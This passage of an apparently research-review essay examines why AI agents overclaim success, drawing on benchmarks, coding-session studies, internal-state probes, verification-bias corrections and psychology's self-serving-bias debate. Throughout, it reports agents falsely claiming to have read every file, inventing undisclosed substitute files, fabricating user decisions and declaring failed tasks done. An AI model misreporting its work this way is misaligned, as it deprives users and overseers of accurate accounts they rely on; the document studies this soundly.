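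overclaim rate = 1 − e × n × s

An overclaiming rate of 60% could arise in three ways. The record might reveal only 40% of the failures, all of which the agent notices and admits. The record might reveal every failure, but the agent overlooks 60% of them and admits the rest. Or the agent might notice every failure and admit only 40%. The agent is concealing something only in the third case. Researchers can at least remove the uncertainty about e, the share of failures that the record reveals, by studying claims the agent can always check against its record.

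### Claims about the agent's own actions

An agent can normally check a claim about its own actions against the tool calls in its record. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a file-review benchmark, to test such claims. The agents reviewed the security of a billing service, the configuration of a company's cloud infrastructure, a payments service awaiting release, 240 mathematical proofs, and 519 documents from a software team's backlog. The code reviews each covered 100 to 221 files.

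Eight of the twelve models ran in their makers' own command-line software, and the other four, all open-weight, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each review 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and included a request to explain how they had scoped their review.

Of the 774 runs (67.9%) that left at least one file untouched, 622 (80.4%) ended in a misleading report. The balance between explicit false claims and omissions varied greatly by model:

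| Model | Incomplete reviews | Explicit false claim | Gap omitted | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

The most extreme explicit false claim came from Claude Sonnet 5, which opened one of the 240 proofs and said it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6 Terra's omission was subtler. It opened 136 of the payments service's 221 files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and Terra never mentioned in its report the 85 files it had not opened.

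An explicit false claim is stronger evidence than an omission, because the agent's own tool calls contradict it. An agent that doesn't mention a gap may have thought it unimportant, although the prompt had asked about the scope of the review. An AI judge sorted the reports into these categories. When Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report contained an explicit claim or an omission, so the 80.4% total is more reliable than the split between the two.

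The false claims also hid defects. The researchers had planted one to four in each review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned their users.

Undetected failure is a poor explanation for these claims, because an agent doesn't need an error message to find out that it hasn't opened a file. Limited context doesn't explain the proprietary models' claims either, since the billing service took up only 3.5% of the smallest of their context windows. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out that limited context affected the open-weight models.

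An agent can still overlook evidence in its record. No single line lists the unopened files, so the agent has to compare the full list of files with its own tool calls. An agent might lose count after opening 175 of 221 files, but hardly after opening one of 240. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that lapses of attention did not cause most of the false claims, because such lapses should produce more false claims in nearly complete reviews.

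The planted defects give a rough measure of how often agents miss things they have no reason to hide. The review's purpose was to find defects, so reporting one could only make the agent look better. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the lines needed to identify them were in the record, but admitted their own gaps in only 19.6% of incomplete reviews. The comparison is imperfect, because recognising a defect requires understanding particular lines, while recognising a gap requires keeping track of a whole session. Still, inattention alone could explain both figures only if agents were far less attentive to their own gaps than to other people's defects.

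Two runs by Claude Opus 5 on the payments service suggest that it could keep track of what it had read. In one, it opened 175 of the 221 files and said it had read them all, "not a sample". In the other, it opened 167 and explained that it had read about 100 files in full and searched the rest for particular problems.

An agent can overstate how many files it has covered without a motive to do so. A search across all the files returns only the matching lines, so the agent may think it has covered every file when it has seen nothing from many of them. That could excuse a vague statement about coverage, but not a claim to have read every file in full.

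Agents also sometimes describe what they expect to find instead of what is there. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single flawed proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and said that every step had a justification, although the flawed step had none. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. A final report could go wrong in the same way if the agent wrote what people normally write after a complete review.

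Training could encourage this. Smyth and colleagues point out that if training tasks were so easy that a model always did the work it reported, training would never have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would emerge only on longer or more tedious tasks. The model might have learned to pursue the claim itself, which would be a motive, or it might just have formed a habit of ending its reports that way when such endings were true. OverclaimBench did not vary what agents stood to gain, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

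### When another agent did the reading

Some agents hand parts of a task to *subagents*, other agents that do the work and send back a summary. The main agent sees the summary but may not see the tool calls behind it. If a subagent falsely says that it read every file, the main agent can repeat the claim in good faith. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

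Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the main agent or a subagent had seen part of it. So when a review with subagents was incomplete, the record of the agent that wrote the report might not have contained evidence of the gap. In that case, e in the probability model would be less than 1, as it is for a silent failure.

To measure the effect of subagents, the team required six models to use them in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600:

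| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Explicit false claims among incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| All misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Agents with subagents left fewer reviews incomplete but were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained. Unverified summaries from subagents could explain part of this drop in disclosure. They cannot explain why agents that did all the reading themselves still gave misleading reports on four-fifths of their incomplete reviews.

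### Failures in plain view

In a long review, an agent has to piece together the evidence of its own failure. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much harder to overlook in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They gave models a user's request and the output of a tool that had already failed, for example because a web page was unavailable, an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. The models only had to reply. Human annotators marked a reply as a false success if it claimed, without support, that the task or an unavailable step had succeeded.

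Six models each replied twice to 100 such tasks. Given a basic instruction to be accurate and helpful, they falsely reported success in 22.8% of replies. The failures were visible, so missing evidence cannot explain these false reports.

The false reports of success were concentrated in certain kinds of task. A fifth of the tasks were neutral. In the rest, the user expected a certain answer, was in a hurry, demanded a choice between options, or wanted the failure concealed. The first three models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron Super 3, falsely reported success in 85.0% of replies to the forced-choice tasks, but almost never in the neutral, hurried or expected-answer tasks. Their overall rate was 28.5%, which implies that they falsely reported success in roughly half of the tasks where the user wanted the failure concealed.

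Each condition used different tasks, so the wording of the requests may not have caused all of this variation. If it did, obedience explains the pattern at least as well as a drive to look successful. When a user demands a choice, the agent has no obvious way to say "I couldn't find out", and the annotators counted an unsupported choice as a false success. An agent with a general drive to look successful should also have claimed success when the request was neutral. However, the models had done no work themselves in these tasks, so they had no failure of their own to defend.

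Zhu and colleagues compared instructions more cleanly by using the same tasks and tool outputs each time. Telling the models not to make unsupported claims, and to disclose what had gone wrong, reduced false successes from 22.8% to 9.3%. Requiring replies with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced them to 0.8%. The models could evidently use the evidence of failure when instructed to.

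These results do not show that the models had become better at judging outcomes. Every task contained a failure, so a model that had only become more reluctant to claim success would have improved just as much. The weaker models were also not always the worst. Under the basic instruction, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 6.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest, 34.0%, although the same Llama model had done worst after explicit denials in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment.

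Agents that encounter a failure in the middle of a task may behave differently from models that receive it ready-made. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. The agents often failed to mention the obstacle:

| Obstacle | Runs in which the agent did not report it, averaged over models |
|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file returned errors | 62.5% |
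| The file did not contain the information needed | 76.4% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% |
| The file to download did not exist | 60.7% |

In a fifth kind of task, the agent could not open the right file but could open one with a similar name. In 53.6% of runs, it used the other file without reporting the problem.

Guo and colleagues define "upward deception" by the mismatch between the report and what happened, so the term does not require an intention to deceive. But they argue that the agents often knew they lacked the information. In one of their examples, an agent looking for a drug's dose got the output "Dose found: None", which took almost no effort to interpret, and still gave a specific dose.

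They also suggest an explanation that doesn't require any intent to deceive. A tool error often appears as a short line in one step, with no indication of how serious it is. The agent may treat it as a temporary fault, carry on and fill in the missing information from general knowledge. In terms of the model, the agent notices the error but doesn't recognise that the task has failed.

Undetected failure is a less convincing explanation when agents invented files. When the file to download did not exist, agents wrote a substitute in 45% of runs and did not disclose that it was synthetic. The agent had created the file with its own tool call, so a weak signal from the environment could not have misled it about where the file came from. GPT-5 also often wrote such files but consistently labelled them as synthetic, and Guo and colleagues counted those runs as honest.

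Many tasks also required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. This supports the idea that a restrictive format makes agents more likely to report false success, but around half or more of the failures still went unreported without it.

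Some agents also had to do a second task after the download. When Guo and colleagues removed that task, DeepSeek's rate of unreported download failures fell from 90% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 90% to 76%, while GLM-4.5's barely changed. An agent with a second task may report on that one and not mention that the download failed. This omission could be a lapse of attention or a way to avoid disclosing the failure.

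### Asking the agent afterwards

The simplest way to find out what an agent knew is to ask it. In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes asking agents whether they had completed the full instructions, and they typically said at once that they had not. Greenblatt thinks this implies that an agent might have known "at some level" that its work was unfinished, but says it is unclear whether that knowledge was readily available to the agent before it was asked.

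When an agent admits a failure as soon as a user asks whether everything is done, the question may have led it to notice the failure. An agent writing a final report is summarising its work and may never compare that work with the instructions. The user's question gives it a reason to make the comparison. An immediate admission therefore shows that the agent could infer the failure with little effort, but it may not have done so earlier.

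Transluce describes a coding session in which an agent used a broken tool for asking the user questions and recording the answers. All 16 calls returned an acknowledgment with no answer in it. After each call, the agent attributed a choice to the user in its written reasoning, and it saved these choices as the user's decisions. When the confused user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had been "effectively making up all the decisions".

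If the agent's earlier reasoning reflected what it believed, it did not recognise that it had invented the 16 specific answers until the user complained. Transluce still classes the case as severe overselling, because an empty reply gave the agent no basis for those answers. That is a reasonable way to judge the quality of a report, but it does not establish what the agent believed when writing it.

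A question can also suggest its own answer. Agolli cites studies in which models abandoned correct answers because a user challenged them, and "did you complete the full instructions?" may sound like a challenge. Researchers can control for this by asking the same question after successes. Suppose an agent says it did not finish after 90% of its failures and 5% of its successes. The admission is 18 times as likely after a failure, so it is useful evidence of failure. If the agent also says this after 80% of its successes, it is mostly yielding to the question.

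Denials are hard to interpret for a different reason, since the agent may be lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that consistent answers to rephrased questions are often enough to establish what a model believes. But a model that is keeping up a lie may lie in those answers too, so questioning is least reliable when the agent really is concealing something.

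Another approach is to ask the agent for a separate account while it writes its report, before anyone has challenged it. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a dedicated self-report that the model produced in the same response as its answer, and the two accounts matched. An agent that misunderstood the outcome would probably make the same mistake in both, and one concealing a failure would have reason to keep them consistent.

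### Reading the agent's internal states

Probes offer a way to study what an agent knew without asking it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which they define as statements that a model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if any of these conditions holds:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result that states it.
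- The model says it when researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say the opposite.
- The model must have learned it to perform well on its training data.

They found that probes can detect knowing falsehoods, including some that nobody could identify from the text alone.

The condition about clear evidence is reasonable when the relevant fact appears explicitly in a tool result. It is harder to apply to the truncated table, where the agent would have to connect a row count with a query result ten steps later. To count that as clear evidence is to assume that the agent noticed the mismatch, which is the point in dispute. The condition about incentives is more useful for identifying a motive, because it depends on the model's output when the incentive is removed.

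However, changing a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it says. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Under ordinary questioning, Gemini kept saying it was Qwen, and it usually gave up the claim only when the researchers presented convincing contrary evidence or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its statements were not lies.

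The same problem could affect a test of success reports. If an agent reports success under pressure and failure without it, the pressure may have led the agent to conceal the failure or to interpret the evidence differently. In the second case, the report could still be a motivated error, but not a knowing falsehood. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers can't avoid these difficulties by looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, because they still have to establish what the model believes before they can tell whether a probe is right.

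*Claim Laundering* (2026) found that a model's internal states can contain evidence of failure that its verdict does not reflect. It tested whether models could tell if an agent's last step had taken effect. In one setting, the record listed the step as successful whether or not it had worked. Probes of the models' internal states separated successes from failures with scores of 0.74 to 0.79, which were 0.16 to 0.24 higher than the scores for the models' own verdicts. According to the study, a successful probe does not show how the model uses the information or why its verdict favours the record.

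Probes can also fail outside the setting they were trained in. In the same study, a probe trained on artificial examples scored only 0.63 on descriptions of real phone screens. A probe that finds nothing also does not prove that the information is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment on 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, three methods of reading the internal states failed to recover the answer, yet internal representations could still steer the model towards it.

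Some failures are obvious from an agent's actions but don't show up in simpler internal measures. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent that had to search for young cats in Seattle on a website whose location box already contained Columbus, Ohio. The agent added Seattle to the existing text instead of replacing it, submitted the combined text without checking, and then tried to correct the box by repeating the same action. Anyone reading the record could see the repetition, but a monitor based on the model's confidence in the words it produced never raised an alarm, because each action was well formed on its own.

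An agent's behaviour may also hint at problems that its report leaves out. *CURA* (2026) studied a system whose records looked clean even when it had failed. The amount of text the system produced predicted its failures better than its reports did, because it had worked harder on the tasks it then misreported. The extra work might mean that the system had noticed a problem, but difficult tasks take more work even when an agent believes everything is going well.

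## How the way reports are checked can distort the count of overclaims and underclaims

People often discover an overclaim by acting on it. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent was updating a pull request (a proposed change to a shared software project). It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong place, and the user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts.

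Suppose an agent merges changes correctly but reports that it failed. The user might discard the work and merge the changes by hand, without learning that the agent's version was good. People discover some underclaims, such as when an agent says it could not send an email but the recipient replies to it. But a report of failure usually gives people a reason to stop checking, so complaints and logs can exaggerate how much more common overclaims are than underclaims.

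The way reports are checked can even reverse which error seems more common. In the probability model, an agent that detected 98% of its failures made 6 overclaims and 14 underclaims in 1,000 tasks. If users discovered 80% of the overclaims and 5% of the underclaims, they would find, on average, 4.8 overclaims and 0.7 underclaims. Overclaims would seem about seven times as common as underclaims, although underclaims were more than twice as common.

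### The four counts a study needs

To measure the lean, researchers have to compare what the agent reported with what really happened, for successes as well as failures:

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | Correct report | Underclaim |
| Task failed | Overclaim | Correct report |

A study of failures alone fills in only the bottom row, so it cannot measure underclaims.

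Advani's customer-service data includes a count of overclaims but not of underclaims. A program checked all 9,876 runs and found 8,146 successes and 1,730 failures. Advani then classified the closing messages of the failures and found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous messages. Nobody counted how many of the successes ended with a report of failure.

If the agents underclaimed on 2% of their successes (an invented rate), they made about 163 underclaims, and overclaims outnumbered underclaims by less than four to one. At 7.6%, the two errors would be equally common. Even then, the agents would be more prone to overclaiming, because they would have misreported 36% of their failures and only 7.6% of their successes.

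Running the same phrase search on the successes would not be enough to fill in the top row. An agent that rightly refuses a forbidden refund may write "I cannot", which the search would count as an admission of failure.

For the personal-app tasks, the missing row can be worked out from Advani's figures. The two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail" did so 454 times, and Advani counted 454 honest failures. Every "fail" entry therefore seems to have come from a task that really had failed:

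| | Agent recorded "success" | Agent recorded "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| 589 successes | 589 | 0 |
| 1,879 failures | 1,425 | 454 |

The zero may not be exact, because the paper's tables differ by two on how many of these entries came from each design. But a program checked every run, whatever the agent had recorded, so uneven checking cannot explain the lean toward overclaims. A hidden program also checked each outcome in CodeActionBench's robot-control tasks, so the same is true there. In complaints and logs, what users fail to notice may exaggerate the lean.

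### Counting errors in real coding sessions

Outside benchmarks, usually no program can establish the true outcome. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a study of SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to log their work. They started with reports that an earlier study had marked as inaccurate, and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem.

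Of the 339 classifiable claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The other 104 claims misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

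The remaining 31% were not underclaims. Yang and colleagues had no category for understated success, so they could have recorded an underclaim only under another category, such as a misread test result, and only if a user had doubted the bad news and the agent had taken it back. They acknowledge that their method favours errors that users notice and agents admit.

The collection may also be missing underclaims. Yang and colleagues note that developers who abandon an agent's work may leave no log of the session. A report of failure, even a false one, is a natural reason to abandon the work.

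To find out how common false reports were, the team also drew a random sample of sessions and checked one work report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning any false or unsupported statement about the work, including a simple miscount. This sample doesn't depend on users' complaints, but it doesn't show whether agents overclaim more often than they underclaim, because the team did not report how many of the unfaithful claims overstated success.

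The annotators also judged each report from the conversation and tool records that came before it. If a silent failure left no trace in those records, the annotators often had no more evidence of it than the agent did. When they could not verify or refute a claim from the records, they left it unresolved, so the 37.24% figure may omit overclaims that only a later test would have exposed.

The count depends on what the annotators expected an agent to verify. Yang and colleagues treated a claim as unfaithful only if evidence contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established. The lack of a test was not enough. For example, one agent said that installing software packages had created a file. The annotators accepted the claim, even though the agent had never looked for the file, because the file had not existed before the installation and the installation had succeeded. The team's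 automated detector was stricter in this case and flagged the claim.

Transluce applied a stricter rule in its August 2026 study of sessions from SWE-chat and from its own staff's coding agents. Its AI judge could count a claim that something worked as overselling solely because the agent had not tested it. For example, if an agent repairs a login page and writes "login now works" without trying it, the judge could count that as overselling even if the page works. That would not be an overclaim as defined here, because the agent achieved what it said it had.

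Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim, of any size, in 37% of reports. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 of its own sessions, but it counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. Because the studies counted different things, comparing their rates does little to show which found more dishonesty.

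Transluce also checked its judge more carefully for false alarms than for missed cases. The researchers reviewed cases that the judge had marked as severe, and had a second AI model argue against each of them. They did no such review for severe cases the judge had missed, although they compared its results with a small set of sessions they had labelled by hand. The true rate of severe overselling could therefore be higher than 1.8%.

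Neither study looked for reports that were too modest. Yang and colleagues recommend that future evaluations do this by comparing overstated, accurate and over-hedged reports of the same work. They warn that penalising only false claims would encourage agents to leave things out. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places when it had added only six. Withdrawing the whole claim would have removed the error but also hidden the six tooltips the agent did add.

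### An agent that never reports failure

The August 2026 study *CURA* compared two agents on the same 361 desktop-computer tasks. The stronger one ran on the model qwen3.7-plus and the weaker one on the much smaller UI-TARS-1.5-7B:

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Tasks failed | 71 | 248 |
| False claims of success | 64 | 118 |
| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |

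Both figures for declared failures have problems. The researchers conclude from them that greater capability improved the agent's work but made it unwilling to report trouble. If they are right, the comparison would support a motive, since the agent better able to recognise its failures was the one that never admitted them.

The stronger agent had a command for declaring failure, but its instructions discouraged using it. They reserved the command for unrecoverable errors, such as losing the connection to the computer, and told the agent not to second-guess an earlier stage of the system, which had judged the task feasible. Elsewhere, however, they told the agent to declare failure as soon as it thought a task was impossible.

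The earlier stage correctly refused 20 impossible tasks but let seven others through. In four of those, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but still deferred to the earlier stage's judgment. Missed evidence cannot explain these four cases, but obedience to the instructions explains them at least as well as a wish to look successful does.

The weaker agent may not have been especially candid. It ended 147 runs without claiming success, and 147 runs hit the limit of 100 steps. If these were the same runs, most of its 142 declared failures were probably time-outs.

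The counts also imply that some of these declarations of failure were wrong. The agent falsely claimed success on 118 of its 248 failures, so it could have correctly declared at most 130. Assuming that no run ended with both a success claim and a declared failure, at least 12 of the 142 declarations must have come from tasks the agent had solved. These would be underclaims if the agent had reported failure, but not if it had run out of steps.

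As with the personal-app designs that always recorded "success", the stronger agent's reports alone cannot show what it noticed or whether it had a motive. Its reasoning is more informative. In one failed run, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then declared the task done. Phrases such as "not working" or "try again" appeared in 83% of its failed runs and 45% of its successful ones, partly because failed runs were 2.4 times as long, giving such phrases more chances to appear. Still, the agent often wrote about difficulties before claiming success, so the fact that it never declared failure does not mean it never noticed trouble.

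### Checkers that make mistakes

One of the stronger agent's 71 failures received a score of zero because the benchmark's program for checking the task crashed. If the agent had solved the task, a correct claim of success would have counted as an overclaim.

Checkers can also be too lenient. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared a benchmark's automated grader with the judgment of software project maintainers. Many of the changes that passed the grader would not have met the maintainers' standards. When unacceptable work passes such a grader, a study that relies on it counts an agent that says "done" as correct and one that admits the work isn't good enough as underclaiming. The study can therefore miss a tendency to overclaim.

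AI judges are also unreliable at detecting false successes. Advani had five models read the records of customer-service runs and decide whether the agent had completed the task, using five sets of instructions. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65 on AUROC, which measures how well the judges separated false successes from true ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not help.

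Confident closing language misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the true outcome. Advani also had a model rewrite the closing messages of failed runs that had been reported honestly, making them sound confident without changing what the agent had done. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. But the wording was only part of the problem, because removing the closing message raised the best judge's score from 0.58 to just 0.64.

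A judge that accepts confident reports as true will classify many false successes as real ones, and so undercount overclaims. It may also undercount underclaims, by accepting an agent's report that a successful task failed, though Advani did not test this. If it makes both mistakes, the agent will seem better at judging its own work than it is.

### Correcting for uneven checks

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a test for a disease. They need to know who really has the disease, but the definitive check may be an operation or a biopsy, which doctors perform mostly on patients with abnormal results. *Verification bias* is the error that arises when the result of the test being evaluated affects who gets the definitive check.

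*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the scan probably missed about 50 cancers in that group. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy lowers the share of cancers caught to 57%.

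Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It assumes that the checked cases in each group are typical of the whole group, and scales them up to the group's full size. The same method works for agents' reports, with "done" and "failed" in place of abnormal and normal scans.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, in which the agent reported 866 successes and 134 failures. Suppose users check half of the "done" reports but only 20 of the "failed" ones:

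| Agent's report | Number of reports | Number checked | Task had succeeded | Task had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" | 866 | 433 | 343 | 90 |
| "Failed" | 134 | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The users know of 108 failures, and the agent reported 90 of them as successes, so it seems to overclaim on 83% of its failures. They know of 345 successes, and the agent reported 2 of them as failures, so it seems to underclaim on 0.6% of its successes.

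To correct these rates, let *a* be the share of checked "done" reports that were false, and *b* the share of checked "failed" reports that were false. Here a = 90/433 and b = 2/20. The estimated totals are:

overclaims = 866a = 180

correct reports of failure = 134(1 − b) = 121

underclaims = 134b = 13

correct reports of success = 866(1 − a) = 686

The corrected overclaim rate is 180 out of 301, or 60%, and the corrected underclaim rate is 13 out of 699, or 1.9%. These nearly match the true rates in the example, 60% and 2%. The agent still overclaims at a much higher rate than it underclaims, but the uneven checks had made the imbalance look much larger.

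The underclaim estimate is fragile, however, because it depends on two cases. If the 20 checks had found only one underclaim, the corrected rate would have been 1.0%, and if they had found none, it would have been zero. Cronin and Vickers show the same weakness in their cancer example. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected share of cancers that the scan caught would have risen from 77% to 87%. The best remedy is to check more of the "failed" reports. This example has only 134, so researchers could check them all.

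The correction also assumes that, within each kind of report, people choose at random which ones to check. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that this assumption cannot be tested from the data if the choice depended on something nobody recorded. Users are unlikely to choose at random. If they mostly check the "done" reports that look doubtful, overclaims will be more common among the reports they check than among all "done" reports, and scaling up from the checked reports will overestimate the total. Researchers can avoid this by choosing at random which reports of each kind to check.

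Another bias arises when the two kinds of report are checked differently. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. The researchers planned to X-ray patients who tested positive. Patients who tested negative would get a phone call after seven to ten days, and an X-ray only if the call raised concerns. Some patients who tested negative had X-rays anyway, and de Groot and colleagues used these to correct the figures. Based on X-rays alone, a negative result was less reliable than the original study had reported, and fell short of the 97% reliability the test needed.

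Users may treat agents' reports in a similar way. They might check a "done" report by running the program for a week, but a "failed" report by glancing at the code. A glance is unlikely to reveal that the program works, so even if users checked every report, they would miss more underclaims than overclaims.

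## The same dispute about self-serving error in people

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about what causes a similar bias in people, called the *self-serving bias*. For example, students who do well in an exam tend to credit their own ability or effort, while students who do badly tend to blame the questions, the teacher or bad luck. Some psychologists argued that people do this to protect their self-esteem or make a good impression. Others argued that ordinary reasoning would produce the same pattern without either motive.

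### Miller and Ross's case against a motive

In their 1975 review, *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, Dale Miller and Michael Ross found some support for the idea that people take credit for success, but very little for the idea that they avoid blame for failure. Some experiments had found the reverse. Ross, Bierbrauer and Polly (1974), for instance, had instructors teach a boy to spell difficult words. The instructors saw their own teaching as a more important cause of his performance when he did badly than when he did well.

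Miller and Ross then offered three reasons why people might take credit for success without wanting to look good.

The first is that people usually expect to succeed, and they attribute expected results to themselves and unexpected ones to circumstances. This can be good reasoning. Suppose a student is 90% sure she understands a subject. Students who understand it fail the exam 10% of the time, perhaps because of badly written questions, and students who don't understand it fail half the time. If she fails, Bayes' rule says she should still be 64% confident that she understands the subject. A stranger who started at 50% should now be only 17% confident that she does. Both reason correctly from the same result, but their different starting beliefs lead her to blame the exam and the stranger to blame her.

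The second reason is that people infer causes from what changes along with the result. Johnson, Feigenbaum and Weiby (1964) asked trainee teachers to teach arithmetic to two boys, who were in fact fictitious. One boy did well throughout, while the other started badly and then either improved or kept failing. The teachers credited themselves when he improved and blamed him when he didn't. Miller and Ross pointed out that, although this looks self-serving, the two groups of teachers had seen different evidence. When the boy improved, the change followed the teacher's renewed efforts. When he kept failing, the result stayed the same despite those efforts, which suggests a constant cause, such as the boy's ability.

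The third reason is that people misjudge how much control they have. In an experiment by Jenkins and Ward (1965), participants pressed one of two buttons on each of 60 trials and saw whether they had scored. Afterwards they rated how much their choices had affected the outcome. The correct method is to compare how often each button led to a score. If both buttons led to a score 80% of the time, the choice made no difference. But participants' ratings mostly followed the number of scores and were almost unrelated to their actual control. Anyone who counts successes without asking how many would have happened anyway will make this mistake, and will feel more responsible for success than for failure.

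### The replies in favour of a motive

Miller himself soon published one of the better-known experiments supporting the other side, in *Ego Involvement and Attributions for Success and Failure* (1976). Participants took a test of social perceptiveness. Afterwards, Miller told some of them that the test was a well-established measure of an important ability, and others that it was new and unproven. He then told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers. Those who thought the test was important took more credit for success and blamed outside factors more for failure.

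The participants learned how important the test was only after finishing it, so this information could not have affected how hard they tried or how the test had seemed to go. A difference in what they experienced during the test therefore doesn't explain the result.

Gifford Weary Bradley (1978) explained how a self-serving motive could lead people to accept blame. People also want others to think well of them, and admitting a fault can make a better impression than an excuse that an observer could easily contradict. On this view, the instructors who blamed themselves for the boy's spelling could have been serving their own interests too.

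This raised the question of whether people believed their self-serving explanations or only said them. Riess, Rosenfeld and colleagues (1981) connected some participants to a machine that supposedly detected their true opinions. If people gave such explanations only to look good, the pattern should have disappeared among these participants. It only weakened, so people seemed both to hold biased beliefs and to exaggerate them in public.

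### Why the experiments did not settle the dispute

In *Attribution Bias* (1982), Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that experiments like these could not decide between the two kinds of theory, because each was flexible enough to explain the findings cited for the other.

A supporter of the cognitive explanation can account for Miller's experiment by saying that news of the test's importance also changed what participants had to reason from. Most people think they understand others fairly well, and have years of experience to support this. A bad score on a respected test of social perceptiveness conflicts with all that experience, so they have good reason to suspect a fluke. A bad score on an unproven test conflicts with it much less. The participants may therefore have had different expectations as well as different stakes. Weary Bradley's reply lets the motivational explanation fit opposite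 results too, since a theory that allows for a wish to seem capable and a wish to seem modest can explain both credit and blame.

These adjustments may be right, but neither theory had specified in advance how strong people's expectations were or which impression they would want to make. Tetlock and Levi recommended that psychologists develop more precise models before attempting decisive tests. Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed this recommendation with a two-stage model. People first select the knowledge they will use to think about a result, then use it to choose an explanation. A motivational manipulation acts on the first stage. Their three experiments examined a popular method of making participants feel that their self-esteem was at stake, and supported the suspicion that the method also has other effects.

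An experiment can answer Tetlock and Levi's argument only if it changes what people gain from a conclusion without changing their evidence or expectations. Raising the importance of a test doesn't do this. Neither does the supposed lie detector, which helps separate what people say from what they believe but doesn't show why they believe it.

Stephan and Gollwitzer (1981) came closer by changing how people interpreted their feelings. They gave participants an inert pill and led some to think it would make them feel aroused. These participants could blame the pill for any agitation they felt about their result, and they explained the result in less self-serving ways. Expectations about the test don't easily explain this, because participants learned nothing about the test from the pill.

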